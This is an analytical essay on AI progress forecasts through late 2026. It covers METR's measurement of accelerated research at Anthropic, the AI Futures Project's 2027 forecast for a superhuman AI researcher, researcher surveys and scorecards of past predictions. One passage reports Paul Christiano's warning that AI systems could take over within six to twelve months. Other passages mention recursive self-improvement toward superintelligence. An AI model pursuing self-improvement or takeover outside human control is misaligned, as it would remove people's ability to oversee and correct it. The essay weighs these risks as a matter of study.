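Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was now in 2027 itself. That is not a return to the original scenario, in which AI can do all the coding by early 2027 and is superintelligent by December. The three forecasters also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong. Their disagreement is at least as striking as any of the revisions. Lifland thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that companies will still need human programmers in late 2070, so no single year could represent all three forecasters'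 views.

The authors graded the scenario more favourably over the same period. In July they found that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. At those speeds, the simple calculation above puts superintelligence between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

A reader who remembered only the January headlines would by then have had a badly outdated idea of the authors' views, and later coverage did not always correct it. When Axios wrote about *AI 2040* in July, it described the earlier scenario as a prediction of "dire outcomes" and did not mention the delay or the reversal. The omission is understandable, since the article was about policy and Axios was not among the outlets the team had corrected.

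## The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revised its August forecasts after less than three months. On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and within a week the AI Futures Project had brought its dates for superhuman AI forward again, this time by a lot.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

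Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence on the first question is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. A forum user read the recent trend from METR's graph as about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year.

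| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes mostly from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

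METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up as it stood in October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the finding that progress had accelerated. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

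Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR quotes the company's reason, which was that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers cannot see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures or the details of possible bottlenecks, so they have to trust METR more than METR considers ideal.

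METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a team member, who declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict had checked that person's work. But the team did not all agree about the doubling, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### From a doubled pace to a superhuman researcher

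Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why going twice as fast might mean that superintelligence is imminent, even though it does not sound that way. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see its redacted parts.

Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each supplied half of past progress, doubling the overall pace while computing power kept growing at the same rate would require methods to improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, research output grows with the square root of the researchers' labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, the range is about 4 to 9 times. As the easy discoveries run out, keeping up the new pace takes even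 more labour, and Cotra settles on a very uncertain figure of 10 times.

Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal emoji polls on Slack that AI made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this a surprisingly good match for the figure of 10. The match is a weak test, because Cotra also thinks the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10, and METR gave the polls little weight.

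The next step in the argument is recursive self-improvement. Cotra calculates that if each speed-up leads to a larger one, a "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year.

Four days later, on 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presented the AI Futures Project's new forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher". This means, roughly, AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if they were the best in the world. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

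Their starting point was METR's pair of estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

its earlier level. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
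|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating without extra computing power | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
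| The team's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic. An error in either source would shift more than one date. The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, which would reduce the 1.7 to about 1.2. A speed-up of 3 would raise it to 2.6.

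The last row keeps only the simulations that match METR's figure. With Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive ones, the full model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, so this discards more than 24 out of every 25 simulations. Discarding them is reasonable if the model was sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong about how AI improves, the remaining simulations may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

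Davidson treats automated AI research and runaway progress, which he calls an "intelligence explosion", as separate forecasts. He updated strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second. He thinks a doubling without any shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about such shortages, but a shortage could still come later. Some better methods may also be discoverable only with much larger training runs.

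The forecast's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits both this distinction and the assumption about a slowdown, even though the team had already seen the effects of putting a year in a title.

### Anthropic may have been catching up

Perhaps the best technical objection comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that discussed METR's report in November 2026. Progress at the leading edge of AI had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Companies train these models through extensive trial and error on problems, rewarding attempts that reach good answers. Anthropic's models showed a speed-up of about the same size, but not until late 2025.

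Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents doing research, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same improvement, arriving a year later. If so, the industry has not doubled its pace twice, and there is much less reason to expect a third doubling.

METR's own figures are consistent with Anthropic having been partly catching up, since the speed-up is smaller, at 1.4 times, when the analysis includes every developer's models. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The catch-up explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI's share has grown since late 2025, but the reasons for that judgement are mostly redacted.

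Another possibility is that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed its much more capable Mythos models, and then continued at its old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one can argue this from the public models alone, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump and found that it fitted the data well, but only if progress also ran about 1.6 times as fast afterwards. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled, but admits that all of this might be noise.

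These alternatives would look different by the middle of 2027. Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year if it was catching up, but should rise faster and faster if AI is accelerating its own development.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who studies how to keep AI under human control, gave three days of talks in November and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. In Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. He wants companies to pause until they are much better at making their models pursue the goals people intend and at protecting the models from theft.

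That period runs from about May to November 2027. A "potential" takeover is a risk rather than a prediction, so if 2027 ends without one, that will not prove him wrong. Events can test only the claim about very rapid progress.

Mowshowitz puts his own odds for 2027 at a little under 50%. He agrees about the danger but worries that some people have gone "too far too fast" by treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He advises against plans that depend on AI either arriving or not arriving in 2027.

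He also criticises forecasters for their surprise. Anthropic's documents had been giving rising estimates for weeks, from at least 1.5 times the old pace to about 1.7 times, before METR estimated 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. On this view, the dates moved so suddenly in November partly because people had ignored earlier evidence, and the forecasts changed more than the facts did.

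The forecasters also had ties to one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as its biggest influence, and METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. They may all be right, but their agreement adds much less to METR's evidence than several independent forecasts would.

### What reached the newspapers

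The Associated Press reported METR's finding on the day it came out. Chan and Huamani (2026) opened *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* by writing that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". They later limited this claim to "well specified tasks" and explained that progress on messier work might be slower.

| METR's qualification | Chan and Huamani | EconoTimes | Bot Mutiny |
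|---|---|---|---|
| The doubling applies to well-specified tasks | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A rate of 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Other assumptions give 1.1 to 2.9 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| The figure for all developers is 1.4 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up | "Much of the reason" | Kept | Kept |
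| METR's team disagreed among themselves | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Partly kept | Kept | Kept |
| AI cannot yet do the most important training work alone | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The agency report kept METR's doubts but left out almost all the numbers readers needed to judge how large those doubts were. Two much smaller outlets kept the numbers, though EconoTimes made at least one questionable change. It described the 12-fold speed-up in the Slack polls as the highest estimate, while Brinsa reports it as the average.

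Specialists made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz presented METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, although METR had only said that those values would not surprise it. Cotra said the comparison was with the previous twelve months, but the earlier period in METR's overall estimate ran from March 2024 to October 2025.

General newspapers carried the finding, at least through the agency. A Pennsylvania newspaper ran the same report under the headline *Research group: Anthropic AI development growing* (Altoona Mirror, 2026), which a hurried reader could take for business news. An Indian daily ran it as *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), and an American broadcaster ran it with "reportedly" in the headline (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). These reprints are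 not enough to show how widely newspapers covered the story, or whether they followed it up with the AI Futures forecast.

By 19 November the dates themselves were in the trade press. Defense One, which covers the American military, ran a story by Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, whose full headline adds that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The standfirst adds that AI is "potentially creating a runaway loop". Of the elements in the AI Futures forecast, this much survived at the top of the story:

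- The uncertainty survived, in the words "may", "as soon as" and "potentially".
- The definition did not. A superhuman AI researcher became superintelligent AI, which is a further step.
- The assumption that nobody deliberately slows development is missing.
- So are the probabilities, including the 35% to 65% for AI that can automate all white-collar work.

Croxton's headline is still more cautious than the forecasters' own, so in this case, at least, the exaggeration began with the forecasters. Mowshowitz could accept the wording "may arrive as soon as next year", although he thinks that probably won't happen.

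### Doubts that grant the measurement

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the AI Futures forecast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. A hospital that gets an excellent diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

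They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. This gap matters for the main estimate in METR's report, which covers only well-specified tasks. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to be good at choosing which research question to pursue, which is not a well-specified task.

The argument about organisations is a strong reason to doubt that AI will automate all white-collar work soon after it becomes able to. It is much less reassuring about Christiano's warning, because a dangerous model could do harm from inside the company that built it, before any hospital had adopted it.

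Google DeepMind provided evidence against a general acceleration. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed an unusually good result for its latest model to more computing power and investment. If a leading laboratory can use AI this heavily without accelerating, Anthropic's speed-up may be due more to factors specific to that company than to AI.

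That evidence weakened at the end of November. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, now called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but it is more recent, and the situation may have changed in the two months between them.

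The technology critic Paris Marx argues that stories of AI doom serve the companies that build it. METR's report appeared when Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public, which fits this suspicion. But a company using doom to raise its value would have had little reason to play down how much AI was accelerating its research, as Anthropic had done. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same document gave an estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was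 low.

The writer M. F. Robbins has a simpler explanation for public indifference, which is that most people have more immediate problems. This fits with American voters giving AI low priority in early summer. Someone worried about next month's rent can reasonably ignore a forecast about 2045. A forecast about next year is harder to ignore for that reason, but only for people who believe it, and after decades of failed predictions few have much reason to. Robbins's point explains why the November forecasts might not change many minds, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

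### Granting the direction

The November evidence fits Dan Williams's view that sceptics should accept the direction of change but question its speed and scale. Nobody in this dispute has evidence that progress has stalled. Even METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, implies that Anthropic was improving its models slightly faster than before, and Google DeepMind's index was rising at a steady rate.

The speed is much less certain. METR's data are compatible with both almost no acceleration and a near tripling, and the catch-up explanation has not been ruled out. The scale is also uncertain, because nobody knows how well progress on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of life. A sceptic can therefore accept METR's report, expect AI to transform a good deal of work, and still think the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is off by ten years or more.

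Sceptics who follow Williams's advice can defend their position more easily, but they concede less than they seem to. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and he was right about the direction of progress but wrong about the timing. Governments deciding whether to slow AI development in 2027 need to know how fast AI will advance, and forecasters and sceptics still disagree about that.

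## Surveys of AI researchers and how their dates have fared

The November forecasts came from a small group of people who knew one another. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has collected a much wider range of opinion by surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The much-quoted date of 2047 comes from its 2023 survey, and some of the researchers' other predictions can now be checked against what happened.

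### What the researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in October 2023. The team invited every author they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people, and about 15% replied. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

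One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar because it includes physical work.

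Each researcher gave three points, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ from the typical researcher's answer. If three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it less likely than not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so another analyst could get a different date from the same answers.

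### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The wording of the question changed the date far more than any choice of curve is likely to change it. All the dates in the table come from the 2023 survey.

| Question | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, when researchers received probabilities and supplied years | About 2040 |
| The researcher's own field, extending its progress so far | About 2042 |
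| Every task, both forms combined | 2047 |
| Every task, when researchers received years and supplied probabilities | About 2057 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |

The researchers put the two milestones 69 years apart, even though jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample does not explain it. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it.

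The order of the questions may have contributed to the later dates for occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for occupations as a whole. The question about tasks also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not, but this difference seems too small to add decades.

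The distant dates also moved oddly from one survey to the next. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The dates for 32 specific abilities, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song, moved only one year earlier on average. The smaller change hardly seems to justify the larger one, so researchers' general impression of AI had probably changed more than their detailed expectations.

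### How two-year-old answers became news

News outlets could have led with 2047 or 2116. PYMNTS put 2047 in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, and mentioned 2116 in the fourth paragraph. TIME (2024) reported an even earlier date, with a 10% chance of machines outperforming people by 2027, but changed "every task" to "almost every task", which is a much easier test.

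PYMNTS published its article in October 2025, when the survey appeared in an academic journal. It said the researchers had released the survey "this month", although the results had been public for more than a year, and it did not mention that the answers were two years old. Other forecasts had changed considerably in the meantime, according to the journal article. The median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

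PYMNTS also called the survey the largest to date, but another team had already published one that was 53% larger, though its response rate was only 4%. PYMNTS attributed the gap between 2047 and 2116 to a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation", but the researchers had been forecasting feasibility both times. The explanation was a sensible guess, because it would make the two dates consistent.

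Specialists made some of the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey question's instruction. In their April 2026 review for RAND, they also give 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, citing "Grace et al., 2025". The citation is correct, but a reader would naturally assume that 2047 was researchers' estimate in 2025. AI Impacts had newer answers, from December 2024, but did not release them until 2026.

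### Criticisms of the survey

In October 2025 the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, replied to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The criticism that many researchers had skipped questions or given up was the weakest, because on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it and 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Some questions had only a few hundred answers because each went to a random selection of people.

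The 15% response rate, which critics also thought was low, appears to be normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people get a rate of around 10%.

People worried about AI may also have been more likely to take part, which would be a more serious problem. Grace accepts that they probably were, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or not at all, the median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. This convincingly defends the extinction figure, but Grace does not report the same check for the dates. The one known bias in the dates is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected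 high-level machine intelligence sooner but were less likely to respond, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier year than 2047, not a later one.

Some critics suspect that the survey's funders influenced the results. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund and that much of the money is spent on paying participants, which is meant to reduce bias.

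The most important criticism for timelines is that researchers have no valid method for predicting such distant events. Grace concedes much of this, and the *FAQ* lists "Experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable" as the survey's first weakness. Grace defends asking anyway, because governments already rely on somebody's guess when they regulate AI or choose not to. This is a good reason to survey researchers, but it does not make headlines that give a single year any more reliable.

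### A mathematical problem solved 28 years early

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. They placed only six of the survey's 39 abilities more than ten years away. One of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize.

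In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems, in November 2026, about 28 years before that date. OpenAI had published a solution to another Millennium problem in September, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

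A strict reader might object that a mathematician guided Claude during the early part of the proof. That objection does not apply to a similar forecast by the LEAP panel, which also counted AI substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who summarised the results on his technology blog, gives 81% for the most confident quarter of the experts and 30% for the least confident quarter.

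These forecasts can be converted into a rough chance for the first year. If the chance *p* was the same in each of the 15 years from late 2025 to 2040, then for the median expert

(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.4, so p ≈ 6%.

For the most confident quarter of experts, the probability was about 10%. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower probability. An event with a 6% chance sometimes happens, so the proof alone does not show that the experts were badly wrong, but they made errors in the same direction on other measures.

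Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected this. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts, his own and those of company leaders with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly.

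| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by early May 2026 |
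| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result also holds in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which gives a lower score than Todd's for late 2025: 33% on one quarter's problems. The median expert had not expected that score until the end of 2030. The institute, which runs LEAP, concluded that the experts were "substantially underestimating" progress.

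Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow partly because AI had begun improving faster in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. LEAP's forecasts for the time horizon fit this explanation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about one every seven months. That was the rate in METR's original chart, but horizons had been doubling roughly twice as fast since 2024.

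His other explanation is that people misjudge percentage gains. Scores on these tests tend to rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two-point gain will predict much too little progress.

The forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

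### Problems with the scorecard

Todd has an interest in finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. The finding helps to vindicate him. He lists his own failures, including giving a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027, but he also decided which predictions to count.

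Other people have looked at different predictions and reached different conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research and fairly close on two other tests, but their forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Many of these forecasters expected human-level AI quite soon, so they were probably more inclined than LEAP's experts to believe in rapid progress, but they are still a clear exception to Todd's "almost everyone".

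*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, collects the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The four failures include Elon Musk's date of 2025 and a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete. Five predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, but they show how much the result depends on selection, since a collection of famous boasts will show hype and a collection of panel forecasts of test scores will show excessive caution.

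Todd's ranking of the groups is also uncertain. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected time horizons to grow faster than the experts did.

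The conclusion about company leaders has the least support, because they did not answer the same questions as everyone else. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this fairly well, at least inside Anthropic. But the rule allows a threefold error, which matters much more for longer predictions. Under this rule, a prediction of AGI in three years could mean anything from three to nine years, and most of the disagreement about timelines lies within that range. The dates the leaders predicted for human-level AI, which Wladawsky-Berger puts between 2026 and 2029, have mostly not arrived yet.

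Apart from revenue, most of the measures in Todd's comparison are tasks with checkable answers, and AI may well be improving faster on these than on open-ended tasks. The researchers surveyed missed this difference when they expected AI to produce the bestselling novel long before the theorem. The difference also helps explain why Marcus chose a Pulitzer-worthy novel as his example of what AI still cannot do, since no computer can certify that a novel is good the way it can certify a proof. A bestseller is an easier target than a Pulitzer, and AI may already have written one.

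Even in mathematics, some predictions are hard to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and she thought her prediction had clearly failed. When she looked more closely in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the result more ambiguous.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

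LEAP's experts predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched AI progress. In this scenario AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outperforms every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average prediction was 23%. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability.

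In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) used an election to explain the difference between a predicted share and a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

A small example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panellist sees a 40% chance of rapid progress, in which case 80% of the panel would vote for the rapid scenario, and a 60% chance of slower progress, in which case 5% would. The average share of votes is

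0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 35%.

A panellist who instead gives the single most likely result will answer 5%. Neither number is 40%, and readers cannot tell from the answer which method the panellist used.

One of the LEAP report's authors at first defended the original wording. The question asked panellists to predict one another's answers, a technique that lets organisers reward accuracy even when there is no objective test. But titotal, the physicist who had found errors in the *AI 2027* model, also challenged the wording. By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger's summary that month still described the result as "only a 23% chance".

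Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option, and seeing three ambitious scenarios may have made rapid progress seem more normal. The report's author replied that the wording "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The choice of scenarios may still have affected the answers, but only a second version of the question could measure that effect.

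Neither problem affects the forecasts in Todd's comparison, because test scores and revenue do not depend on how a panel votes. LEAP's later question about AGI also avoids the confusion because it asks directly for a probability.

### Which doubts the record supports

Several forecasts of AI progress have been too slow, which is a problem for people who dismiss AI forecasts because they always come too early. LEAP's experts and the academic researchers underestimated progress in mathematics, and LEAP's experts also underestimated it in programming. The suspicion that fast progress is mainly something companies talk up to raise money also looks weaker, since most academics in the surveys had no product to sell and still expected slower progress than occurred. The fastest forecasters also made mistakes. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, by its authors' own count.

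These results strengthen doubts about definitions. The same group of researchers can give 2047 or 2116 for nearly the same event, so a headline with one of those years mostly reflects which question the journalist picked. The mathematics result also makes both dates less informative, because researchers who were wrong by 28 years about one distant milestone may be just as wrong about another, in either direction. Many jobs involve physical work, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of when a machine will be able to wire a house.

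The record also supports people who expect AI to change the economy slowly. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief economist of Apollo, an American investment firm, saw "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth". Customers were by then paying AI companies far more than superforecasters had expected, so businesses found the products worth buying even though they had not yet turned them into measurable growth.

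The November forecasts depend on the claim that AI will improve itself to superintelligence soon after it matches people, which events have not tested. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. Much the same group did not expect AI to prove a famous theorem until the 2050s, so their answers are weak evidence against a rapid take-off.
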